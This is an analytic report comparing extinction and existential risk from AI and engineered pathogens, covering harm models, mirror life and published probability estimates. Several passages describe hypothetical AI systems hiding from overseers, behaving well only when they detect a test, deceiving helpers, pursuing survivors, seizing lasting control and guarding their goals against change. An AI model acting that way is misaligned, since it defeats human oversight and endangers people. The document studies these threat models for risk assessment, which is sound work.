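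No row in the table separates AI and synthetic biology from all the other risks. All five risks are human-made, and all five could at least arguably cause extinction. The newer technologies differ from nuclear weapons and climate change in that small groups can access them and they can copy themselves, but both claims are only partly true of AI.

Nanotechnology, if it works, fits the six claims about as well as AI or synthetic biology does. People stopped worrying about it because progress was slow and they expected a warning, but neither reason is among the six claims. The usual case for pairing AI with synthetic biology therefore relies on an unstated seventh claim, that the technology exists and is advancing quickly. This is true of both, and it is probably the best explanation for why nanotechnology was dropped from the original group of three.

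### Where the pairing breaks down

A sufficiently capable AI system might plan against the people trying to stop it, studying them and hiding until they stop looking. A pathogen can evolve through mutations that help it evade a vaccine, but it does not plan. Health authorities can therefore test a defence against a disease and expect the result to hold until the pathogen changes, whereas developers who test an AI system have to consider that it might behave well only because it has detected the test. The contrast is weaker when someone releases a pathogen deliberately, because the attacker can plan, but the attacker is still a person whom the police can identify and arrest.

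The two technologies also differ in cost. Training the most capable AI systems takes large data centres and budgets that only a few companies and states can afford, while much biological work takes only an ordinary laboratory and trained staff. A regulator would therefore have few organisations to monitor for frontier AI development, but a great many universities, companies and hospitals for biology. The difference narrows once an AI developer publishes a finished model, because others can then run and modify it for far less than it cost to train.

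The danger from biology fits Bostrom's case of a technology so destructive and easy to use that a few malicious people can devastate civilisation. Competition between AI developers looks more like another of his cases, in which a small number of powerful actors have strong incentives to do something dangerous. In his alternative history of the atomic bomb, American scientists find a 1% chance that their test will ignite the atmosphere and need ten more years to settle the question. They might still go ahead for fear that Germany will get the bomb first. Companies or states that fear losing an AI race could reason in the same way without wanting to hurt anyone. In biology, better screening of laboratory staff might help while a dangerous technique is still hard to use. It would do little about an AI race, where agreements between the leading developers would be more useful.

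Finally, biology has a much longer history as a weapon than AI. Several states ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain biological and nuclear weapons. The United States gave up its programme unilaterally because, according to Joy, such weapons would take enormous effort to create, but hostile states and terrorists could then copy them easily. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to the other countries that joined. Joy called this a "shining example of relinquishment", but he left out that the Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it. AI has no equivalent treaty. Governments openly develop it for military use, so a ban on dangerous systems would first require agreement on which ones to forbid.

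### Other groupings

In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. They urged the world to give the danger of human extinction from AI the same priority as other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Rees.

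AI is grouped with pandemics and nuclear weapons because of the severity of the risks and because governments already treat the other two as their responsibility. The grouping does not depend on low costs or self-copying, since neither applies to nuclear weapons. It also covers pandemics of every origin, which brings in the long record of natural disease and makes the comparison easier for the public to understand. Critics, including people at Human Rights Watch, objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once.

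In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess groups synthetic biology and AI with fossil fuels and nuclear weapons. He thinks all four could grow exponentially and out of control, and that competition between nations makes them hard to restrain. His point about competition is persuasive, because a country that limits any of the four on its own may fall behind its rivals. His point about growth fits fossil fuels less well, because pathogens and nuclear chain reactions sustain their own growth, while fossil fuel use grew because people kept building machines that burned them. Bess also ranks the possible damage differently from most writers on existential risk. He expects the harm from synthetic biology and AI to stop at human extinction, but thinks a nuclear war or severe climate change could make the planet uninhabitable for most forms of life.

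### Shared features or shared founders

The pairing may reflect who studies these risks as much as the risks themselves. Armstrong, who wrote the chapter on the twelve risks in the 2015 report, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed. Seven of the 23 people whom Pamlin and Armstrong list as taking part in workshops or providing input also worked there. One of the seven, ÓhÉigeartaigh, was also executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Rees co-founded that centre, according to CSER's *Sunday Times interview Martin Rees*. Another of the seven, Nick Beckstead, prepared the nanotechnology review for Open Philanthropy, which has also funded much of the work on AI and biology. Agreement among authors in such a small group is not independent evidence that the two risks belong together.

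However, these personal ties do not explain why nanotechnology dropped off the list. Drexler was a visitor at the Oxford institute, and Beckstead had worked with him there, so loyalty to colleagues should have favored keeping it. Joy's essay is also evidence against a purely social explanation, because he grouped the technologies in 2000, before either institute existed. But he was not completely independent of this tradition, since he took his picture of nanotechnology from Drexler's books.

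Groups with a wider membership or audience tend to treat the two risks separately. The 2023 statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2021 report covered biological warfare alongside other weapons of mass destruction and gave pandemics and AI a chapter each. This suggests that shared features and rapid progress explain why AI and synthetic biology both appear on lists of serious risks. The habit of pairing them, apart from nuclear war and climate change, probably owes more to the institutes and funders that work on both.

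## Scale: how much harm each could do

Either a pandemic or an AI catastrophe could kill hundreds of millions of people. Writers who think AI could do more harm are mostly thinking of the worst outcomes. They expect a pandemic to leave survivors who can rebuild, but think a hostile AI system might pursue any survivors or keep humanity permanently out of power.

### Three barriers to extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three defences that a threat must get past before it can end the human species. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps a catastrophe from reaching global scale. Resilience keeps some people alive after a global catastrophe, and able to recover from it. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability over a given period is a product:

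*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe causes extinction. Because *g* and *e* are conditional on the earlier stages, the formula does not require the three stages to be independent.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify threats by how they get past each defence. Their examples include an engineered pandemic and an AI catastrophe.

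| Stage | Terrorists release an engineered pathogen | An AI agent kills people to stop them interfering with its goals |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Malicious: a small group intends the harm | Unseen: the developers do not foresee the harm |
| How it becomes global | Cascading: it grows in many moderate steps, from person to person | Leverage: one sudden jump in ability gives the system great power |
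| How it reaches the last survivors | Vector: people carry it with them | Agency: the system deliberately seeks them out |

The numbers in the next table are only illustrative. They show how much the result depends on the last factor.

| Illustrative case | *c* | *g* | *e* | Global catastrophe (*c* × *g*) | Extinction (*c* × *g* × *e*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that leaves isolated survivors | 10% | 20% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.002% |
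| Pandemic that also threatens isolated groups | 10% | 20% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| AI catastrophe that leaves isolated survivors | 5% | 20% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| AI catastrophe in which the system pursues survivors | 5% | 20% | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |

In these examples, a pandemic is twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe. If both leave isolated survivors, a pandemic is also twice as likely to cause extinction. But if the AI system pursues survivors and the pandemic does not reach them, AI is 250 times as likely as a pandemic to cause extinction.

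Real forecasters also disagree most about the last factor, *e*. Dividing each group's XPT forecast for extinction from an engineered pathogen by its forecast for catastrophe gives a rough *e* of 1 in 3 for the biorisk experts and 1 in 80 for the superforecasters. The two groups' catastrophe forecasts are much closer together.

Halving any of the three factors halves the risk of extinction, but a factor close to 100% is usually hard to halve. If an AI system could get into almost any refuge, building more refuges would achieve little, and people would have to rely on prevention and response.

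### Why a pandemic would probably leave survivors

To cause extinction directly, a disease would have to kill almost everybody. Michael Vermeer led a 2025 study of extinction risk from AI at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease killing 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Leaving fewer than 7,000 survivors would take a death rate above 99.9999%.

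Some people could survive without natural immunity by avoiding infection. Some already spend months without outside contact or have several years' food stored, and others would isolate themselves once they heard about the disease. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention submarine crews, isolated peoples and people in disaster shelters as groups that a disease would have to reach to kill everyone.

Biology also limits how many dangerous properties one pathogen can combine. A disease that kills nearly everyone it infects is likely to make them very ill quickly, which leaves them less time to infect others and makes cases easier to identify. Changing one property often affects another. In an experiment published in 2012, scientists altered an animal virus so that it could pass through the air between laboratory mammals. The altered virus spread less readily than the 2009 pandemic influenza virus,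 and none of the animals that caught it through the air died.

People also change their behaviour during an outbreak. The philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, writes that restrictions in Wuhan and Hubei province may have reduced Covid-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020. Vaccines then helped to end a global pandemic in progress for the first time in history. Even if most governments did much worse than this, humanity would survive as long as one country kept the disease out.

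The historical record is also reassuring. The great plagues killed 25% to 50% of the people in the regions they struck, and those societies faltered but recovered. Thorstad knows of only one confirmed case in which disease wiped out a mammal species, a rat that lived on a single remote island. Disease more often contributes to extinctions, and researchers have identified it as one factor in 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. This fits ÓhÉigeartaigh's view that disease threatens humanity more in combination with other disasters than alone.

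In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100. Thorstad does not rule out extinction from an engineered pathogen, but he argues that this estimate needs strong evidence that the book does not provide. Ord points out that biotechnology is getting cheaper, that pathogens escape from laboratories and that states have built biological weapons. Sceptics accept all this, but none of it shows that anyone could make a disease capable of killing everyone. A thousand-page report that the US government commissioned on research that makes pathogens more dangerous included no scenario with more than 80 million deaths. That many deaths, about 1% of humanity, would meet Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe but fall far short of the common 10% threshold.

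Thorstad's evidence from the Soviet biological weapons programme is weaker. The programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height, and he quotes an expert who concluded that they never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. But an army wants a weapon that it can aim and that spares its own side, so a disease that spread around the world would have failed by that standard however many people it killed.

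One critic of *The Precipice* divides the path to extinction into five steps:

- a pathogen with the right properties to cause extinction is possible
- scientists become able to make it within the next century
- someone makes and releases it
- public health measures fail in every major country
- nobody develops a vaccine or treatment in time

Multiplying five small probabilities gives a tiny result, but the steps overlap. One of the right properties for a pathogen is being hard to stop with quarantine and medicine. If someone rates the first step very unlikely for that reason, counting the same reason again in the last two steps makes the estimate too low.

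### How an engineered pandemic could be worse

Most of this evidence comes from natural diseases. Natural selection favors pathogens that infected people pass on, and any deaths are a by-product. A designer could try to make a pathogen lethal and combine properties that seldom occur together in nature. But any trade-offs caused by how the human body works would remain, and natural selection would act on the pathogen again once it was spreading.

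Past experience is also weak evidence about the biology of the distant future. Commenters on Thorstad's post pointed out that nobody today could have empirical evidence about what amateur biologists will be able to do in 2085. They also objected to his remark that 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 would not cause a single existential catastrophe, arguing that the fear concerns much deadlier diseases. Both replies are fair, but they show only that Ord's estimate might be right and do not supply the evidence Thorstad asked for.

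Several pathogens could also be released at once. Vermeer's team concluded that a combination could probably be almost 100% lethal. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, because a group that has no contact with outsiders avoids every pathogen, however many are released.

A pandemic could also kill indirectly. Gopal and colleagues (2023) describe a "wildfire" scenario in which disease disrupts food, water, power and policing, so people who escape infection might still die of hunger or violence. The critic who listed the five steps doubts that such effects would kill all the survivors, because as more people die, each survivor has more stored food and countries find it harder to wage war. But stored food helps only people who can get to it, and farming and water supplies need workers.

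Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the deadliest accident in aviation history to illustrate how disasters combine. After a terrorist attack at one airport, airlines rerouted their planes to another, which became so congested that pilots could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two planes collided on the runway. A pandemic could similarly weaken humanity's defences against a war or famine it would otherwise survive.

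Existential catastrophe also includes outcomes short of extinction. Ord accepts that a natural pandemic is unlikely to kill everyone, and he attributes most of the remaining existential risk from natural disease to a permanent collapse of civilisation. Thorstad replies that Ord gives no real argument for expecting such a collapse. Societies recovered from past plagues, which partly supports Thorstad, but those plagues were regional. A society that lost half its people could still trade with its neighbours and learn from them, whereas a worldwide collapse might leave nobody able to help.

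Koch and colleagues (2019) estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Many indigenous peoples survived, but they lost control of most of their land to the newcomers.

### Mirror life

Some biologists fear that harmful mirror organisms could come to live in the surrounding soil, water and plants. Isolation would protect people much less from these organisms than from a disease that other people carry.

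Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost entirely one form of each, with right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Mirror life, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries, including leading biologists, warned against mirror bacteria in *Science*. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise the bacteria, and that the predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack them.

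Some of the scientists behind the warning explained in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they seldom call for bans on research, but wanted work on mirror bacteria to stop unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would not pose unacceptable risks.

Mirror bacteria could be a "habitat risk" in the classification by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, meaning a risk that damages the environment so badly that it can no longer easily support human life. A remote community that never met an infected traveller might still starve because its crops had died.

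The evidence for these fears is limited. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a workshop held in Washington in September 2025, where speakers disagreed about how dangerous mirror cells would be in nature. They did not know how quickly immune systems would respond, whether predators could eat mirror organisms, or whether such organisms could survive outside a laboratory. One speaker thought that natural barriers might limit progress towards making mirror organisms. Others stressed that mirror molecules, as opposed to living mirror cells, offer significant benefits with few risks, for example as long-lasting drugs. The group that requested the workshop has 11 of the people who wrote the 2024 warning on its advisory committee, so the organisers are very unlikely to have chosen the topic to play down the danger.

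Scientists agree more about whether to build a mirror organism. The synthetic biologist John Glass said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea, according to Ireland (2026), *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some scientists think mirror life is still more than ten years away and would be very expensive to create.

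Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that mirror life has to be stopped before anyone makes the first organism, because containment might be impossible afterward. They expect few reliable warning signs. They recommend that the United States work with other scientific powers, especially China, and commit to not creating mirror life even if it suspects others are trying.

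If the 2024 warning is correct, *e* could be far higher for mirror bacteria than for a disease that only people carry. Nobody can fully test the warning without making the organism, so for now it rests on what biologists know about mirror molecules, immune systems and ecosystems.

### Would an AI system have a reason to kill everyone?

An AI system that can plan could look for a shelter, cut off its supplies or persuade someone inside to open the door. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that an opponent who can anticipate survival plans may find it easier to get past the last barrier to extinction. But the system would need some reason to act, or at least goals it could pursue regardless of whether people lived.

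Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. A highly intelligent machine might therefore have making paperclips as its only goal and, like Bostrom's calculating machine, destroy people in the process.

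Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. The first concerns general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do, including reflecting on goals and changing them for moral reasons. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. They see no reason why a system with general intelligence could not question its goal. But they doubt that one with only instrumental intelligence would look beyond its task, just as a chess program can play superbly with no information about anything beyond the board.

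Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, vastly improved program for the board game Go. To be dangerous, the program would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. They ask why a program that could think so broadly could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider such ideas and reject them. If its only goal is to win, it judges everything by the effect on winning, including whether to adopt a different goal. It will usually win more games by keeping the goal it has.

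Häggström imagines an exception in which a more powerful AI orders a paperclip-making AI to protect ecosystems instead, promising it a mountain of paperclips if it obeys and destruction if it refuses. The paperclip-maker would change its goal because that would produce more paperclips. He also leaves open the possibility that objective moral truths exist and could change a superintelligent system's goals.

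Häggström is right that understanding human morality does not guarantee acting on it. But his reply assumes that the system has one fixed final goal, which real AI systems may not have. Müller and Cannon concede that they could be wrong and that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could still cause very significant damage.

If their objection succeeds, an AI system is less likely to turn against people, but a hostile system could still do just as much harm. The objection is also of little help if a person deliberately gives the system a destructive goal, although few people want to kill everyone, as Thorstad's side of the biological debate also points out.

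### Could an AI system succeed?

Vermeer's team asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tested it against nuclear war, disease and climate change.

| Means | Could it cause extinction? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not | All 12,000 or so warheads would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and could not irradiate all farmland |
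| Pathogens | Plausibly | Lethality could approach 100%, but the system would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves |
| Ordinary global warming | No | People could move to cooler places, even the poles |
| Much more powerful greenhouse gases | Yes, in large enough amounts | A few hundred megatons could make the whole planet uninhabitable |

Isolation would not protect people from a heated planet, so this method avoids the main obstacle to killing everyone with a disease. But an AI system would have to arrange industrial production on an enormous scale without international monitors stopping it.

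Vermeer says that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after society collapsed. The last condition is especially demanding because computers need electricity, cooling and repairs. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to. His team therefore did not confirm its original hypothesis, and found that extinction would be very hard to bring about but possible.

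The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objects that a superintelligent system would not be limited to the methods on RAND's list and might find one that no human analyst has considered. This is a real limitation, but it would apply to any study, however many methods it examined. It is a reason not to treat extinction as impossible, but it gives little guidance on how likely extinction is.

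### Losing control without dying out

The Existential Risk Observatory also argues that an AI system could take power long before it could kill everyone. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. Once in control, an AI system could take as long as it needed to cause extinction, if that was its aim.

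The comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded the Netherlands and could enforce the surrender. An AI system would need its own means of enforcement, or people willing to provide them. On the other hand, the Netherlands regained its freedom because other countries defeated Germany, and a world controlled by AI would have no outside allies.

People might never regain control from an AI system, even if they survived. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), published in *Science*, lists an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous AI systems as a risk alongside large-scale social harms and malicious use. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues exclude such outcomes from their model because it covers only extinction.

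Existential catastrophe includes both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but never regain control. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a global AI catastrophe is 1%. If it happens, there is a 5% chance of extinction and a further 30% chance that people survive without ever regaining control. The risk of extinction is then 0.05%, and the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.35%, seven times as high.

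AI rule could last because software does not age, people can copy it, and, if Häggström is right, a system would usually protect its own goals from change. But the critic of *The Precipice* who listed the five steps argues that an AI system's values might change over time, as human values do, and that power depends on more than intelligence. Hitler and Stalin won power by taking over existing institutions and inspiring loyalty or fear. An AI system that relied on human helpers would have to stop them from turning against it, though this difficulty would largely disappear if machines ran the factories, power stations and weapons.

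People also disagree about how bad life under AI rule would be. It might be comfortable or miserable. Anyone who measures harm by lost potential could consider even a comfortable version almost as bad as extinction, because people would no longer choose humanity's future.

### The premises behind AI's heavier tail

A risk has a heavy tail if its most extreme outcomes are likely enough to account for much of the expected harm. Many researchers think AI has a heavier tail than synthetic biology. This holds for extinction only if AI systems can run and repair the infrastructure they depend on. Without that ability, a system that killed everyone would soon stop working, so a system acting to preserve itself would have a reason to keep people alive.

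The system would also have to remain hostile or indifferent to people as it became more capable. If Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligent system would question such goals, it would be much less likely to pursue survivors deliberately. An AI disaster caused by accident or misuse might then leave isolated survivors, as most pandemics would.

For synthetic biology, the comparison assumes that some people would escape the disease and eventually rebuild. This assumption could fail if mirror life left no survivors or if civilisation collapsed permanently. If either is likely, the risk of extreme harm from biology could be as great as that from AI.

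If permanent loss of human control counts as a catastrophe alongside extinction, the case for AI as a risk on that scale depends less on machines being able to operate without people, since an AI system could leave people alive and have them do the work. But the case then depends on AI rule being lasting and on the moral judgement that losing control is nearly as bad as extinction.

These premises matter much less to someone mainly concerned about a disaster that kills tens of millions of people, because an engineered pandemic could kill that many without reaching any isolated communities.

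## Probability: the published estimates and how far to trust them

In nearly all published estimates, AI is more likely than engineered pathogens to cause human extinction. The ratio between the two probabilities ranges from less than three to almost forty, depending on who made the estimate. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against the outcome, so the main way to judge these estimates is to look at how people produced them.

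### How researchers arrive at a figure

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 66 sources that estimate the chance of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a related disaster. It grades each method on several criteria, including rigour, meaning how well the method uses the little evidence available.

| Method | How it works | Rigour |
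|---|---|---|
| Individual judgement | One person weighs the evidence and names a figure | Low to medium |
| Survey | A researcher collects many people's figures and usually reports the median | Medium |
| Structured elicitation | Experts give figures, consider each other's reasons and revise | Medium to high |
| Extrapolation and simple models | A researcher extends a pattern in past events to larger ones, or multiplies the chances of successive steps | Low |
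| Adapted scientific models | A researcher applies an existing model, such as one of pandemic influenza, to extreme cases | High |

Small research groups seldom have the skills and money to adapt a scientific model. An estimate based on one person's judgement is the easiest to produce, but it usually comes with no measure of uncertainty. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to specific data, a model or a formal argument.

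Scientists in many fields use expert opinion when data are scarce. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how sure they are of their answers. Beard and colleagues found that few people who published opinions about existential risk mentioned such training or stated how uncertain they were.

Extrapolation also depends on judgement, although it looks more objective. Two groups of researchers estimated the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a global pandemic. Both multiplied the chance that a worker would catch the virus by the chance that the infection would then escape control. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

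Past events can also mislead. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can work out how often they occur. And because no one would be alive to record a human extinction, its absence from history is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

An estimate also needs a time period. If an event has the same chance *p* of happening every year, its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that teams in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) applied this calculation to past epidemics. The teams most often put the historical rate of diseases that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which gives a 20% to 24% chance of at least one by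 2100.

Most forecasters then lowered the figure because of vaccines, antibiotics and better disease surveillance. Both groups had the same history to work from, but superforecasters cut the figure for natural pathogens about sixfold, to a final median of 3.6%, while biorisk experts cut it less than threefold, to 8.1%.

### Extrapolating from biological attacks and accidents

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the risk of extinction from biotechnology in three ways. The estimates are rough orders of magnitude, meant to show whether preventing the worst biological disasters is worth the money.

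In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction before 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would.

Their second estimate multiplies steps. It starts from the thousand-page report on dangerous pathogen research that the US government commissioned:

- The report put the chance that an accident in American research would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year.
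- It judged deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the figure.
- They assumed that the United States does a quarter of such research, so they multiplied by four to cover the world. This gives a chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.
- They assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe.

The result is between 1 in 60 million and 1 in 1.25 million a year. It depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000 used in the last step. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this figure "somewhat arbitrary" and meant it to be very cautious. If it were 1 in 100, the final risk would be a hundred times higher, and no past event shows which figure is closer to the truth. The formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues has the same problem with *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

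The third estimate uses a power law. Studies of terrorism with chemical and biological weapons suggest that the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is roughly *x*<sup>−0.5</sup>, so an attack is a tenth as likely to kill at least 100 times as many people. By this formula, about 1 in 70,000 attacks would kill at least 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of about 1.4 in a million.

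The exponent for war is −0.41, so about 1 war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. If a new war starts every two years, biological weapons account for a tenth of wars that large, and a tenth of those lead to extinction, the annual risk of extinction from biological warfare is about 0.5 in a million.

| Basis of the estimate | Risk of extinction over about a century |
|---|---|
| 2008 survey, engineered pandemics | 2% |
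| Pathogen research, accidents and misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law, terrorism | 0.014% |
| Power law, war | 0.005% |

The survey figure is more than 12,000 times the lowest figure from the models. The models' estimates also depend heavily on their assumptions. Using the exponent for war instead of the one for terrorism would make an attack seven times as likely to kill 5 billion people. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in the record that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only one killed anybody, and it killed five people. The estimate is therefore valid only if the power law holds for attacks a billion times as deadly as any in that record.

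Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Better vaccines could make the true risk much lower. They think the main source of future danger is that technology could let many more people build advanced biological weapons, but their models leave this out.

They add that uncertainty about a very low estimate usually means a higher risk. Suppose a model gives a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the real risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. This is a good reason not to take the lowest figures in the table literally, but it does not justify the survey's 2%, which has no calculation behind it.

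Figures also change as people repeat them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite Rees for a 50% chance of human extinction, although he was writing about the survival of civilisation.

### Why AI has no comparable record

Biologists can at least count attacks, laboratory accidents and epidemics, and a small outbreak involves the same process as a pandemic on a smaller scale. Roman Yampolskiy has compiled past failures of AI systems to look for a trend, but Beard and colleagues note that he did not turn it into a probability. A list of such failures would be a weak basis for one, because most of them involve systems that people could correct or switch off, and a loss of control is by definition a case in which they could not.

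Analysts can still break an AI catastrophe into steps. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes an example by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, with probabilities for events by 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced skills that can plan and act strategically (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
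- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as more than $1 trillion in losses (65%).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the chance that all four happen, about 14%. Carlsmith then allowed for the chance that such damage would not become a permanent catastrophe, which lowered the figure to 5%, his original estimate.

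Critics of Carlsmith's calculation can identify exactly which step they dispute and see how changing it affects the result. For example, halving the probability of the third step halves the final estimate. But all of Carlsmith's inputs are judgements, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie could take some of theirs from records. Carlsmith's calculation also covers only one way a catastrophe could happen and leaves out deliberate misuse.

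Beard and colleagues warn that when a survey asks about each step separately, multiplying the group's median answers can give a very different result from its median answer to the whole question. For example, a group's median estimates might be 50% for the arrival of superintelligence and 10% for extinction if it arrives, but its median estimate for extinction by superintelligence need not be 5%.

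### The main estimates side by side

The estimates in the table use different definitions, so the safest comparison is along each row. Ord set out his in *The Precipice*.

| Source | Period | Outcome | AI | Engineered pathogens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference survey, 2008 | By 2100 | Extinction | 5% | 2% | 2.5 |
| Ord, 2020 | Next 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 10% | 3.3% | 3 |
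| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | By 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 |
| XPT experts, 2022 | By 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | By 2100 | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2.13% | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| XPT experts, 2022 | By 2100 | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 12% | 3% | 4 |

In the rows for XPT experts, AI experts gave the AI figures and biorisk experts gave the pathogen figures.

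The Oxford survey was a quick poll of people at one conference, and Sandberg and Bostrom themselves warned against relying on it. The median probability given for superintelligent AI killing a billion people was the same as for it causing extinction, so participants seem to have thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone.

Ord's figures are one person's judgement after long study. His figure for AI includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Counting such futures probably raises his figure for AI more than his figure for pandemics, and may explain some of the difference between his figures and the forecasts of extinction.

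The XPT was much more elaborate. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then debated in mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' reasoning. Many spent dozens of hours on it. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes for accuracy, so for the long-range questions they rewarded participants who correctly predicted the other participants' forecasts.

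Hadshar also lists an estimate from a writer named Fodor, who puts the chance of extinction by AI by 2120 at 0.0005%. Ord's figure is 20,000 times as high. The published estimates for biology span about as wide a range, from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest model to Ord's figure, even though biology has a historical record.

#### The chance of extinction after a catastrophe

Dividing the XPT's extinction forecasts by its catastrophe forecasts, as before for engineered pathogens, gives a rough *e* for AI as well.

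| Forecasters | AI | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 18% | 1.25% |
| Experts in each field | 25% | 33% |

The superforecasters' figures imply that an AI catastrophe is about 14 times as likely as an engineered pandemic to end in extinction, which supports the view that AI has the heavier tail. The specialists' figures do not support this view, because biorisk experts were at least as pessimistic about survival after an engineered pandemic as AI experts were about survival after an AI catastrophe.

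For engineered pathogens, the gap between the two groups' forecasts widens with the death toll. The biorisk experts' forecast was 2.6 times the superforecasters' for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, nearly four times for one that kills more than 10%, and a hundred times for extinction. On AI, the experts' forecasts were about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction.

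Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, shows why this difference matters by using the XPT forecasts to ask whether speeding up science would do more good than harm if it also brought new biological weapons closer. With the superforecasters' figures, the benefits to health and income outweigh the harm unless people place an enormous value on humanity's distant future. With the experts' figures, in one version of the model, faster science does more harm than good if people value that future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' figures.

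#### Lower thresholds and other risks

Including natural pathogens raises the superforecasters' estimate for biological catastrophe to 1.8%, which narrows the gap with their 2.13% for AI. They put the chance that nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity at 4%, higher than for AI or biology, but the chance that it would cause extinction at only 0.074%.

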